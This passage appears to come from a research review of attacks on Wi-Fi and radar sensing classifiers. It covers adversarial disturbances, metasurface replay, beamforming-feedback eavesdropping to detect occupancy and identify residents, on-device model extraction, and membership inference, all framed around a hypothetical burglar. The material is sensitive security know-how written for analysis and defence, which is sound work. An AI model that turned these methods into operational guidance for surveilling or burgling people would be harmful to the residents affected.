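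Gretta and Price also treat the harder case in which points close to the threshold are nearly indistinguishable from it. There they accept any point where the odds are close enough to even. That would often be good enough for a burglar too, because the radar's output is almost random within that narrow band and he gains little by locating the boundary more precisely.

Neither method can fix an error that repeats, because the calculations assume that errors are independent across trials. If Tom has left a door open and the changed reflections push a query over the boundary, every repeat gives the same wrong answer, and the attacker becomes more confident in it.

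### What physical limits did to attacks on Wi-Fi sensing

In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) come closest to testing this argument on models that sense people. They trained five neural-network architectures on four sets of CSI recordings. Two sets came from a laboratory (six activities, and 14 people to identify), and two came from commercial devices in homes and offices (five activities, and five people to identify). They then disturbed the recordings to make the models misclassify them, using disturbances between 1% and 56% as strong as the signal.

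Each attack ran with and without limits meant to imitate a real channel. The limits force a disturbance to vary smoothly across neighbouring frequencies and over time, and to have correlated effects on the antennas, as reflections do. Without them, the attacks altered particular frequencies at particular instants more precisely than any radio path would allow.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the disturbance on a different model trained on the same recordings. A universal attack uses one fixed disturbance for every input. The table gives average success rates in percent, first without the physical limits and then with them.

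| Attack | Activity, laboratory | Activity, homes and offices | Identity, laboratory | Identity, homes and offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5 → 27.1 | 75.4 → 19.3 | 8.2 → 7.0 | 2.2 → 5.4 |
| Transfer | 8.8 → 3.5 | 14.4 → 5.0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Universal | 59.1 → 30.3 | 72.3 → 20.5 | 0.6 → 0.1 | 10.9 → 0.1 |

On average, the limits cut the success rate of attacks on activity recognition by between about half and three quarters, but the results varied widely. In one setting on the laboratory data, an attack on a small convolutional network still succeeded 51.2% of the time under the limits, compared with 96.9% without them.

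Attacks on identification mostly failed even without the limits. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is intrinsically easier to defend, but their experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Any wrong answer counted as a success against activity recognition, whereas an attack on identification had to produce a particular wrong name, which is harder on any classifier. The burglar faces this harder task, because a random resident's name may not open the door he wants. The identity results are therefore good evidence that a disturbance he designs on an independently trained model is unlikely to work. They are weaker evidence about one designed on a surrogate trained on the target's own answers, because that surrogate might agree with the target much more closely.

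The values in the transfer rows, which matter most to an attacker who has to work from a copy, are low throughout. But Gopalakrishnan and Hailes altered the data digitally, after the receiver had extracted the CSI, and they call their limits a proxy for the physical channel. A real attacker would also have to send the disturbance over his own radio path, which could make the attack harder, though he might find a physical method that the proxy rules out. The experiment measures how easily an attacker can cause mistakes, but nobody has measured how much the same limits would slow a boundary search.

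### Interfering from the router

Over-the-air attacks on systems that sense people exist. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes WiAdv, an attack that fooled a Wi-Fi gesture recogniser more than 70% of the time and kept working in different environments because its designers simulated the reflections. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues object that WiAdv and similar attacks rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as that the attacker knows the target's architecture or can synchronise perfectly with its input. Their own system, GRAW, requires neither.

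GRAW runs on the router and interferes with the preamble from which a device measures the channel. The device knows that the router should have sent x, so it divides what it receives by x. If the router sends x + b instead, the device computes

h·(x + b) / x = h + h·b/x

If a path weakens the signal to 0.8 times its original strength, a preamble sent 10% too strong yields a measurement of 0.88. The altered preamble takes the same path as the legitimate one, so the channel mismatch that made the separate transmitter fail doesn't arise. The router can also estimate that path from the packets the device sends back.

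GRAW trains a surrogate model on recordings of the relevant activities and calculates which disturbances would fool it. This calculation requires the whole recording, including measurements that a live attacker doesn't have yet, so GRAW trains a second network to imitate the disturbances from only the last five channel measurements. This network produces a new disturbance every 20 to 25 milliseconds and doesn't need the target's window length or any of its outputs. In tests on recorded channels from five environments, GRAW reduced the accuracy of seven activity-recognition models to that of random guessing. In a live test between software-defined radios, it cut a classifier's accuracy by more than half while 99.7% of data packets still got through.

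This is a strong reply to the claim that an attacker needs exact knowledge and exact timing, but a much weaker one to the claim that the attacker can't deliver a chosen input. In one dataset, the classifier labelled most of the disturbed recordings "turn", whatever the person was doing. Pushing a classifier towards one dominant answer is enough to ruin it, but an attacker searching for its decision boundary has to place each query at a particular point.

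The number of antennas also limits the router's control. One preamble reaches every receiving antenna, so a change scales the measurements at all of them by the same factor. If it turns 0.8 into 0.88 at one antenna, it turns 0.5 into 0.55 at another, and the router can't raise the first while lowering the second. GRAW uses the closest available compromise, which reduces its effectiveness little when the aim is confusion. An extraction attack would need the whole measurement to be right.

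GRAW is meant to protect residents from a device that spies on their movements. It doesn't read the target's outputs, so it doesn't extract a model or test membership. It also needs control over the preamble that ordinary Wi-Fi chips and even open-source router software don't provide.

### Replaying a recording into the room

A metasurface comes closer to working as a data port. It is a flat panel of small reflectors, and a computer can switch how they affect radio waves. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a 36 by 25 cm panel with 256 reflectors, each with two settings. The attacker records a real event, such as somebody walking, then looks for a sequence of settings that makes the radio channel in an empty room match the recording.

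Trying all 2²⁵⁶ settings is impossible, so Kortz and colleagues trained a network to predict the panel's effect on the channel and used it to find the setting that best matched each instant. Training from scratch took about 30,000 measurements. After a small change in the antennas' positions, fewer than 1,000 new measurements were enough. When the attacker could measure the victim's channel and had to match only one antenna pair at one frequency, the copy was nearly as close to the original as the laboratory's repeated measurements were to each other. Accuracy fell as a single setting had to match more antennas and frequencies.

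The attacker's hardest problem is again learning the channel at a receiver he doesn't control. Kortz and colleagues tested several ways to do this. In one, the attacker overheard the unencrypted beamforming feedback information (BFI), used it to learn how the panel affected the channel, and replayed the breathing of a person who took ten breaths a minute. Three published breathing monitors reported 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute.

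Two other attackers could not directly observe the victim's channel. Both faced a classifier that distinguished five activities and was right on 92% of genuine recordings. The first attacker hid an antenna at the mirror image of the victim's position, and the classifier assigned 58% of the replays to the intended activity, compared with 20% for guessing. The second rebuilt the equipment in a different room, practised there, and then carried the panel to the victim's room, where 34% of the replays succeeded. Part of the second attacker's loss came before any replay, because the classifier recognised only 46.7% of the genuine movements recorded in the replica.

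These results show that an attacker can make a classifier they know nothing about detect a chosen event far more often than chance, so the radio channel doesn't make such attacks impossible. The conditions are demanding, however. The attacker needs a recording of the event and access to the room to install the panel. The room also has to stay still, because the panel's settings become out of date when devices or people move. This particular panel works in the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band, so it wouldn't affect a 60 GHz radar.

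Kortz and colleagues didn't use their panel to extract a model or test membership either. It could in principle help an attacker do so, because its search accepts any target channel, including the midpoint between two recordings. But it may not be precise enough. In the two tests without a direct view, the average error across the band was about −14.6 dB, or roughly 19% of the signal's amplitude. Even if two recordings differed by as much as the whole signal, the third halving of the gap between them would move the query by only 12.5%, which is less than that error. Repeating the query would average out error that varies between trials, but not a constant offset between the replica and the real room.

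The attacker who recorded the beamforming feedback information (BFI) sees the channel more accurately and could presumably search more finely. But he may not need to query the classifier at all, because the same breathing monitors also worked on the recorded feedback.

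## The case that attackers have easier routes to the same information

On this view, attacks through a classifier's outputs may well work but still matter little, because the people in a position to carry them out usually have an easier way to get the same information. A burglar who wants to know whether someone is home can record the household's Wi-Fi from a car outside, without copying the classifier in the hallway. A competitor who wants the classifier itself can buy the same radar and try to read the network out of its memory.

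The case is strongest for occupancy, which is all that many finished sensors report. Xiao and colleagues detected it from outside the building, using the beamforming feedback information (BFI) that devices indoors send to the router. Because BFI travels as data packets, walls weaken the signal but don't change the numbers in it. The attack detects a moving person from changes in the BFI's amplitude, and a person sitting still from a breathing rhythm in its phase. It needs no training in the victim's home.

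With a receiver 20 metres away, the attack correctly identified occupied homes 82.7% of the time and empty ones 96.7% of the time. If a home is empty half the time, a burglar who relies on a single "nobody home" result will find someone there about 15% of the time. A Matter sensor's "unoccupied" message would give him similar information, but he would have to break into the hub to read it.

### Recognising a person from Wi-Fi feedback

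BFI can also identify people. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) recorded 197 people walking through a room at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and obtained usable BFI for 161 of them. Each person walked the path about 40 times at a normal pace. The router collected about ten reports a second, so a typical walk produced 40 reports, each with 740 values. A neural network trained on four fifths of the walks correctly identified the walker in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Trained on only a fifth of the walks, about eight per person, it was still right more than 90% of the time.

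Todt and colleagues expected channel state information (CSI) to work better, because BFI is compressed and arrives less often. With the same simple kind of neural network, CSI reached only 82.4%. They suggest that the compression may remove noise, or that BFI may contain more spatial detail. BFI is also much easier to collect. An attacker needs an ordinary Wi-Fi card but no Wi-Fi password, and one receiver within range picks up the reports from every device in the house.

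The attacker has to enrol people first, because the network is trained on labelled recordings of each person and can't identify a stranger. Todt and colleagues suggest using the address that a phone transmits as the label. An attacker could record someone walking past with their phone and recognise them later when they aren't carrying it. The network always outputs one of the enrolled people, so it would misidentify a visitor as one of them. The experiment didn't test people from outside the training set.

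Enrolment also depends on the position of the Wi-Fi devices. When the network trained on reports from one device and was tested on reports from another elsewhere, its accuracy fell below 5%, except with two devices mounted one above the other, where it passed 25% in one of the two train-test directions. If Ruth's family moves the laptop that sends the reports, the attacker probably has to repeat the enrolment. A television or smart speaker that stays in one place would be a better source for him.

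The 99.5% also comes from favourable conditions. Participation took up to an hour, so each person's training and test walks probably came from a single visit, in the same shoes and clothes. To check whether the network was recognising the state of the room instead of the walker, Todt and colleagues gave it recordings of the empty room made between participants. Its two best guesses included the person before or after only 2.34% of the time, which largely rules out the room as an explanation, but not the shoes. The participants had also agreed not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. It is not known how well the attack would recognise Ruth a month later, in a winter coat.

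### What an attacker's own radar can reveal

An attacker can infer a target's traits without enrolling the target, by training a classifier on other people. Tamayo Gonzalez, Soderi and colleagues, in *Inferring Personal Attributes with a Mmwave Radar*, recorded 23 volunteers walking at normal and fast speeds, 20 times each. Their radar produced ten frames a second, each a cloud of up to 64 points reflected from the body. For each trait except sex, they split the volunteers into a higher and a lower half. They then trained classifiers on 18 people and tested them on the other five, repeating this five times with different people.

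The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of a deep network and of two simpler methods. The simpler methods compress the points with standard techniques (singular value decomposition and principal component analysis) before classifying them.

| Trait | Deep network | Singular value decomposition | Principal component analysis | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 82.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 52.2 |
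| Height | 79.0 | 77.6 | 68.6 | 52.2 |
| Waist | 69.0 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 52.2 |
| Arm span | 71.0 | 78.2 | 64.0 | 52.2 |
| Sex | 67.0 | 66.2 | 78.5 | 56.5 |

Even the best method for each trait was wrong about 18% of the time on weight and 21% or 22% of the time on the others. A correct answer reveals only which half of a small group somebody belongs to, not their weight in kilograms. The best method also differs by trait, and choosing it after seeing the test results overstates accuracy. Each test included only five people, so misjudging one of them on every walk lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

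The results still show that a radar can pick up bodily traits of people it has never recorded. It is less clear whether that helps an attacker, since somebody close enough to aim a radar at Ruth can usually see how tall she is. Tamayo Gonzalez and colleagues point out that some radars work through walls, which would make the attack more useful, but their volunteers walked in a single test room.

An attacker with no names or training data can also use radar data to link two recordings of the same person. Ahmed, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *mmFHE* on a public dataset of 60 GHz radar recordings of 50 children, which other researchers had collected to measure vital signs. They reduced each recording to a list of features and compared the lists in pairs by cosine distance, which measures how much two lists differ in direction. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.981, meaning that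 a random pair of recordings from the same child looked more alike than a random pair from two different children 98.1% of the time.

The comparison is less decisive when there are many candidates. Suppose an attacker has one recording of a child and looks for the matching one among recordings of all 50 children. Each of the 49 wrong children has about a 1.9% chance of appearing to match better than the right one, so on average roughly one of them will. The comparison would narrow the search to a few children but often wouldn't identify the right one.

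Ahmed and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify 12 people from radar recordings of hand gestures. It was right 99.9% of the time on later recordings from the same session, and 78.6% of the time on gestures it hadn't trained on. The attacker in all these tests is a cloud server that receives raw radar data for processing, so the paper proposes processing the data in encrypted form. A burglar would have to intercept that data or point his own radar at the same people. The tests support the third view because the identifying information was in the raw signal, so nobody had to attack a classifier to get it.

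### Taking the model from the device

An attacker who wants the model can start by looking for its file. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, searched about 210,000 Android apps and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could extract 48.8% of all the models, and 33.8% of the distinct ones, from the app packages without breaking any protection. The first figure is higher because apps often reuse the same unprotected models. An earlier count they cite found between 34% and 76% unprotected, depending on the app store.

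Protecting an app's model doesn't always stop attackers from extracting it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study in which 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the protected apps. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could extract models from about four in five of the apps. Models in Apple's own software can also be extracted. Agyemang and Asante (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple system images and devices, and converted 155 previously unreadable bundles into models that other software can load.

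The simplest protection is to encrypt the file, which adds little delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model on a phone in 0.02 seconds. But the app has to decrypt the model before using it, so a readable copy ends up in memory, and some developers have shipped the key inside the app. Developers can also obfuscate the model, which leaves it readable but hard to interpret. A stronger option is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software can't read. These environments tend to be slow and have little memory, so a large model has to run partly outside, and the traffic between the two parts can leak information. An 11 KB gesture network should fit entirely inside, though the sensor's chip may not have such an environment.

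Copying a decrypted model from memory was harder than the published attacks suggest when Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten encrypted models from real apps. They didn't recover a complete, usable copy of any of them. Some apps blocked their tools, and others ran the model only after the user provided a local bank account or phone number. This is encouraging for developers who encrypt their models, but ten models are a small sample, and a more patient attacker could meet the account requirement.

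These counts all cover software for phones and similar devices, much of which anyone can download. A sensor's neural network is stored in a chip's memory, which the manufacturer can lock. *TinyML Security* (2024) describes a setting on one maker's microcontrollers that stops debugging tools from reading the memory but still allows updates. It also recommends encrypting sensitive firmware. The counts don't show how many sensor manufacturers lock the memory or encrypt the firmware.

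Even a locked chip has to accept data from its own sensor, which gives an attacker who owns the device a way in. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes replacing the sensor with a small computer that supplies chosen inputs and reads the predicted label electronically. This is still a query attack, but it avoids nearly all the physical obstacles of the previous section. If a radar accepted substitute data, no query would need repeating, so the 2,500 queries that a label-only membership test needed on images would take 83 minutes at two seconds each, compared with an estimated 53 hours over the air.

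A radar bought in a shop gives an attacker the manufacturer's network and whatever it has retained about the volunteers whose data trained it, but nothing about Ruth, whose enrolment walks are only in the unit on her wall. The shop model would be enough for a competitor or for somebody investigating the volunteers. A burglar would need the radar from Ruth's hallway, and he would already have to be inside her house to take it.

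Some attacks recover a model by observing the hardware that runs it. A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing vary with the calculation it performs, and researchers have used these side channels to recover the structure of networks and sometimes their weights. The attacker generally has to hold the device or run software on the same processor. Nayan and colleagues tested two such published tools. One reproduced its published results but failed on models from real apps, and the other supported only outdated hardware.

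A tampered chip could also leak the weights by hiding them in ordinary Wi-Fi traffic. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such a leak and estimates that a nearby receiver could collect the largest model tested within two hours. The prototype left out the AI accelerator and took the weights from an external source. The attack also needs the help of whoever designs or manufactures the chip, so a burglar or most competitors could not carry it out.

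### What the other routes can't reach

The routes differ in what they require and in what they yield:

| Route | Access | Equipment | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhearing Wi-Fi feedback | Within range of the network, no password | Ordinary Wi-Fi card, plus labelled walks to identify anyone | Presence, and the identity of people recorded earlier |
| Sensing with a radar | Near the person | Radar and recordings of other people | Rough bodily traits, links between recordings |
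| Reading out the model | The app, or a device of the same make | Computer, sometimes hardware tools | The model, but no list of who trained it |
| Side channels | Usually the device itself | Measuring equipment or software on the chip | The network's structure, sometimes its weights |
| Covert radio leak | A chip tampered with in design or manufacture, then Wi-Fi range | Radio receiver | The weights |
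| Querying the classifier | A data interface, or the room where the sensor is | Suitable recordings, or a way to produce signals | A copy, evidence of who was in the training data, possibly reconstructed inputs |

Direct sensing works only on people who are present. If a fall detector was trained on recordings of one clinic's patients, a receiver outside the clinic can pick up the current patients, but the people in the training data may have left years ago. The trained model may still respond differently to their recordings than to other people's, and an attacker can't detect that difference by sensing the building.

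An attacker who steals the model still has to run a membership test with a recording of a person to learn whether that person was in the training data, because the weights contain no list of names. Nayan and colleagues count membership inference among the attacks that a stolen model makes easier. The thief can see the full prediction vector even if the product shows only a label, and can run as many inputs as they like. Easy theft therefore makes leakage through the model's outputs matter more for the people in the training data, contrary to the third view.

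An attacker can also query the classifier from another country with a stolen cloud account, whereas Xiao and colleagues' receiver had to be close enough to pick up packets. The account could also expose stored results, which Han and colleagues mention as a possible leak. If the hallway radar kept a year of entries such as "Ruth, 18:10", the attacker would see a history that a receiver installed today can't recover. But reading a log requires no attack on the classifier, so this example partly supports the third view. Querying reveals more than the log only if the account lets the attacker submit recordings or see the scores behind the names.

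Eavesdropping on Wi-Fi feedback may also become harder. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes a form of beamforming feedback with a formal privacy guarantee. Todt and colleagues consider encrypting the feedback reports, but warn that this would require changing the Wi-Fi standard and could leave devices incompatible. Neither change would affect what an attacker can learn from a radar classifier's outputs.

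For now, an eavesdropper could combine the two routes. BFId requires him to know who is walking during each training recording, and the hallway radar reveals this by setting the light to each resident's brightness. He could record the brightness alongside the Wi-Fi and use it to label the data for his own identifier. This would spare him the separate enrolment that BFId otherwise requires, without submitting any queries. The combination is untested, and the radar's mistakes would become errors in his labels.

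## Can an attacker copy the classifier from its answers?

The first two views differ most directly on extraction, which depends on getting answers to known inputs. A few studies of radio signals and small devices are relevant, but researchers use "surrogate" for quite different things, and some measure success in ways that don't require a copy.

### What makes a copy good

Suppose two attackers each build a copy of the hallway radar and try it on the same ten walks. The answers are invented.

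| Walk | Right answer | Radar | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary walks | Various | All right | All right | All right |
| Tom carrying shopping | Tom | Ruth | Tom | Ruth |
| A stranger walking slowly | Stranger | Ruth | Stranger | Ruth |
| Ines in heavy boots | Ines | Ines | Tom | Tom |

The radar classifies eight walks correctly and copy A classifies nine, so copy A would suit a competitor. But copy A gives the same answer as the radar on only seven walks. Copy B is correct on only seven but matches the radar on nine, including the slow stranger whom both misidentify as Ruth. The burglar is looking for that mistake and would not find it with copy A.

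Accuracy does put limits on agreement, which the earlier sections called fidelity. If the target is right on a share a of the test inputs and the copy on a share b, both are right on at least a + b − 1 of them. On at least |a − b| of them, one is right and the other wrong. So

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Copy A could have agreed with the radar on 70% to 90% of the walks, and it agreed on 70%. When both models are nearly perfect, the range narrows to almost 100%. High agreement then proves little, because any two good classifiers agree, even if the maker of one never saw the other's answers. The share of the target's mistakes that a copy repeats is a better sign of copying. Copy A repeats neither of the target's two mistakes, while copy B repeats both.

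Transferability needs a separate test, and Oliynyk and colleagues found no agreed way to run it. In 12 papers on image classifiers, the largest alteration allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger alterations transfer more easily, so the papers' scores can't be compared.

### Learning from overheard decisions

Wireless researchers came to this problem through jamming. In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) explain why the query attacks used on text and image classifiers wouldn't work on their target. The target is a radio that shares a channel with other traffic and transmits only when its classifier judges the channel idle. The attacker measures different signal strengths from his own position, so even a perfect copy of the classifier wouldn't reliably give him the target's answers.

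The attacker listens for the short acknowledgement that a receiver sends after each successful packet. He trains a network to predict from his own last ten measurements whether an acknowledgement will follow, and jams whenever it predicts one. In simulation, he needed to listen for 1,000 time slots, half for training and half for testing. Over 500 slots, the network then missed 16 of the 383 packets that would otherwise have got through, and wrongly predicted an acknowledgement in 17 of the other 117 slots. The jamming cut deliveries from 0.766 to 0.050 packets per slot.

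This attack is damaging, but the attacker's network takes different inputs from the target and answers a different question, so it isn't a copy. Much of the damage didn't depend on that network, since an attacker who only compared the current signal strength with a well-chosen threshold cut deliveries to 0.140. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) and *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019) use the same kind of network for another purpose. In the first, the attacker transmits while the radio is checking the channel, so that the radio wrongly stays silent. According to both papers, the attacker's classifier will be neither the same as the target's nor similar to it.

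*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) examines how much the attacker's position matters. The target listens for a background transmitter and sends only if it classifies the received signal as noise. The attacker records the same transmitter from his own position and labels each recording by whether the target then sends. He trains a surrogate model on these pairs and uses it to design a signal that should make the target classify a real transmission as noise.

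In the simulation, the attack worked less well the further the attacker was from the background transmitter, even when his distance from the target stayed the same. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues attribute this decline to the mismatch between what the attacker and the target receive. Giving the surrogate a different network design made almost no difference. One of their comparisons suggests that clear reception matters too. An attacker at half the target's distance from the transmitter did better than one at the same distance as the target, although the second attacker's recordings resembled the target's more closely. The simulated conditions favor the attacker. His labels are always correct, he knows the channel to the target, and in most tests he knows the exact input. The attack was less successful when he had to use his own recording instead of that input.

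*Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) comes closer to a real copy. The target is a service provider, such as a mobile base station, that admits or refuses devices according to the phase and power of their signals. The attacker overhears a device's signal and labels it by whether the provider starts communicating with the device. The provider trained its classifier on 8,000 signals. The attacker had 1,000, and the surrogate reached almost 100% accuracy. Shi and Sagduyu don't report how often the surrogate agreed with the target, but they describe the target as close to 100% accurate too, so agreement on signals of this kind must have been high.

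The task was very easy, however. In the target's training data, every authorised device used QPSK, which sends two bits at a time by choosing among four phases. The other devices used BPSK, which sends one bit at a time by choosing between two. Shi and Sagduyu recorded each QPSK symbol twice to get equal numbers of features, so the 16 phase values of an authorised signal form eight nearly identical pairs. In a BPSK signal with random bits, each pair matches half the time, and all eight match in only one signal in 256. A classifier that only checked the pairs would be right more than 99% of the time without learning anything about a device's hardware or channel.

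An intruder would want to know how the provider treats a QPSK signal from an unauthorised device. The target's training data contained no such signals, and a surrogate's near-perfect score on the easy cases doesn't show whether the surrogate would match the target on them. The signals were probably simulated, since Shi and Sagduyu describe no radio hardware and draw the measurement errors from fixed numerical ranges. They built the surrogate mainly for a membership test, which is a separate question from whether an attacker can copy the classifier.

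At the hallway radar, an attacker could use the same method by recording walks with his own receiver and noting the light. Unlike someone searching for the boundary over the air, he wouldn't have to repeat trials, but he couldn't choose which walks the classifier judged. If people walk down the hallway 20 times a day, collecting 1,000 decisions would take 50 days. In Shi and Sagduyu's experiment, half of the attacker's signals came from the refused class. To match that share, he would need 500 walks by strangers, which would take more than 16 months if one stranger passes the radar each day.

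### Two studies that queried the target

AlQahtani, Alshayeb and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Wi-Fi-based Environmental Continuous Two-Factor Authentication*, attacked a classifier that helps confirm a login by using the signal strength of nearby Wi-Fi access points to predict whether a user's laptop and phone are within seven feet of each other. The researchers collected 4,825 samples with two Raspberry Pis and trained several kinds of model. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 92.2% of the time.

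To imitate an extraction attack, AlQahtani and colleagues altered the signal strengths in their dataset, ran the altered records through the forest, and trained a second forest on its answers. This is a real query attack, run on a computer with data files. But they don't state the number of queries, and they show the second forest's results on the original test data only in a chart, without a figure for how often the two forests agreed. The attack also started from the researchers' own dataset, which an outsider wouldn't have.

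They conclude that the attack affected the random forest but not their other models, and they credit their use of several models together. The evidence doesn't support this, because the attack queried only the forest and so couldn't show whether the others were harder to copy. An attacker who wants to imitate the system could also train on its combined answer, without working out what each model contributed.

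The result is still relevant to products because this system's apps send their measurements to a server. An attacker with an account might be able to submit invented readings from a modified app and see whether the server accepts them. AlQahtani and colleagues didn't try that. Each record in their data also has only a few values, so even a successful copy would give little evidence about whether networks that take spectrograms as input can be copied.

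In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) used neural networks small enough for cheap hardware. They trained a surrogate on the target's answers to artificial queries. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column gives the range of possible agreement, calculated with the formula above, if both accuracy figures come from the same test set.

| Task | Target | Copy | Possible agreement |
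|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3 | 90.0 | 89.3 to 90.7 |
| Three hand gestures | 92.4 | 69.2 | 61.6 to 76.9 |

The gesture data came from a motion sensor, not a radar. The copy of the gesture classifier performed much worse than its target even though the two networks were the same size, so the artificial queries are a more likely cause than a lack of capacity. Shah and colleagues don't report how many queries they used, so it is unclear whether more would have closed the gap.

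The researchers extracted the models on a powerful computer, then moved them to a Raspberry Pi and an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller with Wi-Fi. Accuracy didn't change on either device. This shows that a stolen model can run on small hardware, but not that an attacker could steal one by querying a small device. The researchers also altered inputs so that the target gesture classifier misclassified 95.8% of them, but they describe this as an attack on the target itself, so it doesn't measure how useful the copy would have been.

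### Surrogates that use none of the target's answers

An attacker can sometimes fool a classifier without learning anything from it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* gives an example with LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. The target classifier distinguishes ten LoRa transmitters. The attacker buys ten others, records 36,000 packets from each, and trains a surrogate classifier to distinguish them. The attacker then looks for a single disturbance that makes the surrogate misclassify any packet, and applies it to the target.

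The target misclassified up to 81.7% of packets in the test that combined different devices, a different kind of network and a late start to the disturbance. The disturbance had about 1.6% of the signal's power, and the researchers added it to the data digitally rather than transmitting it over the air.

The attacker's surrogate here can't agree with the target on any packet, because the two networks have no classes in common. The surrogate chooses among the attacker's ten transmitters, and the target chooses among the victim's. A surrogate can therefore be useful for an attack without being a copy in the ordinary sense. The attack succeeds because any wrong answer counts. At high power, the disturbance pushes the target's answer for every packet towards one device, so nine out of ten answers are wrong and only packets from that device are still classified correctly. An intruder who wanted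 to pass as a particular device would need more control over the target's answer.

The surrogates in studies of human sensing are also trained without the target's answers. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021), which covers radar that recognises activities, defines a surrogate as a model trained on data similar to the target's. The surrogate in GRAW, the router-based system of Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, learns from true labels.

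This weakens the second view when the attacker only wants to confuse the classifier, because blocking queries doesn't stop an attack that needs none. It matters less for the burglar, who needs the classifier to give one particular wrong name. Independently trained models were almost no help with that in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's tests, so he has a reason to try extraction.

### An experiment that could settle it

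No published study seems to have extracted a Wi-Fi or radar classifier of people and stated how many queries it used, though a less visible one may exist. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data in machine learning, treats any fidelity figure as inseparable from the number of queries, and its own test allowed 500 queries.

Research on images suggests how many queries to try. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most attacks used up to 50,000 queries, or between 0.01 and 1 for each image in the target's training set. The radar dataset of Yanik and colleagues contains 6,300 separate two-second recordings, or three and a half hours in total. At the same ratios, an attack on a classifier trained on that dataset would take between 63 and 6,300 queries, which over the air means between two minutes and three and a half hours of movement. Attacks that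 start without real images used at least 100 queries per training image, which for the radar would be at least 630,000 queries, or 350 hours.

An activity classifier would be the best first target because it allows a proper control. The researchers would train it on one group of people, give the attacker recordings of a second group, and test on a third. The attacker would label his recordings with the target's answers and train a copy on them. For the control, the researchers would train the same network on the same recordings, labelled with the activities people actually performed. If both networks agree with the target equally often and repeat equally many of its mistakes, the target's answers gave the attacker nothing he couldn't have got by labelling the recordings himself.

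They would then run the attack three times with the same budget, once with prediction vectors, once with hard labels, and once over the air. In the over-the-air version, people move in front of a working sensor while the attacker's own receiver records them from another position. The attacker then pairs each recording with the sensor's visible answer. The difference between the second and third results would measure how much protection the radio channel gives. Any recordings the attacker uses to check his copy against the target should count towards the budget, as Oliynyk and colleagues recommend. To measure transferability, the researchers would fix the permitted disturbance in advance, design disturbances on the copy and on the control network, and try both sets on the target.

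A gait classifier is harder to test this way, because there is no true label for which resident a stranger's walk resembles. Only the radar's answers contain that information, so the burglar could learn more from a copy here than in activity recognition. He would learn it slowly from hard labels, though. If the radar misclassifies 2% of strangers' walks as Ruth's, 1,000 queries would give him about 20 walks labeled "Ruth", and most of the other 980 would be labeled "stranger". Prediction vectors would show him how close each of the 1,000 walks came to being classified as Ruth's.

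## Do membership attacks on radio classifiers detect membership?

Shi and Sagduyu copied a base station's admission decisions to test for membership. They report an accuracy of up to 97.88% for their attack, which extends the one that Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) introduced a year earlier in *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*. But a membership attack can score well without detecting membership. If an experiment takes members' signals from one set of radios and non-members' signals from another, an attacker who recognises the radios gets every answer right, even if the classifier has memorised nothing.

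### The attack over the air

The phase and power that the target classifier works from depend on both the device and the radio path. The device's hardware shifts the phase by an amount φ_d. The path to the receiver shifts it by a further φ_c and multiplies the transmitted power p by a gain g. When an authorised device sends the bits 00 in QPSK, the receiver measures

phase = π/4 + φ_d + φ_c + noise

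power = g·p + noise

Each sample covers 16 bits, which gives 32 numbers. The target network has three hidden layers of 100 units each and about 23,700 parameters in total.

The attacker receives the same transmission over another path, so his 32 numbers, X, differ from the target's. He wants to know whether the target's version of the signal was in its training data. His surrogate predicts the label Ŷ that the target would give, and a second network, the inference model m, turns X and Ŷ into a probability of membership. He trains m to maximise

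G(m) = ½ · (mean of ln m(X, Ŷ) over members) + ½ · (mean of ln(1 − m(X, Ŷ)) over non-members)

A model that always outputs 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that outputs 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for every non-member scores −0.11. The maximum score is zero. To calculate the mean over members, the attacker needs signals that he already knows were in the training data, and both papers assume he has them.

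Setting 1 in the later paper has three authorised users, and non-member signals may come from the same devices as member signals. The table gives the percentage of each group that the attack identified correctly. The runs with equal power and equal phase come from Shi and colleagues.

| Signals | Members | Non-members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised users stronger | 85.7 | 91.5 | 88.62 |
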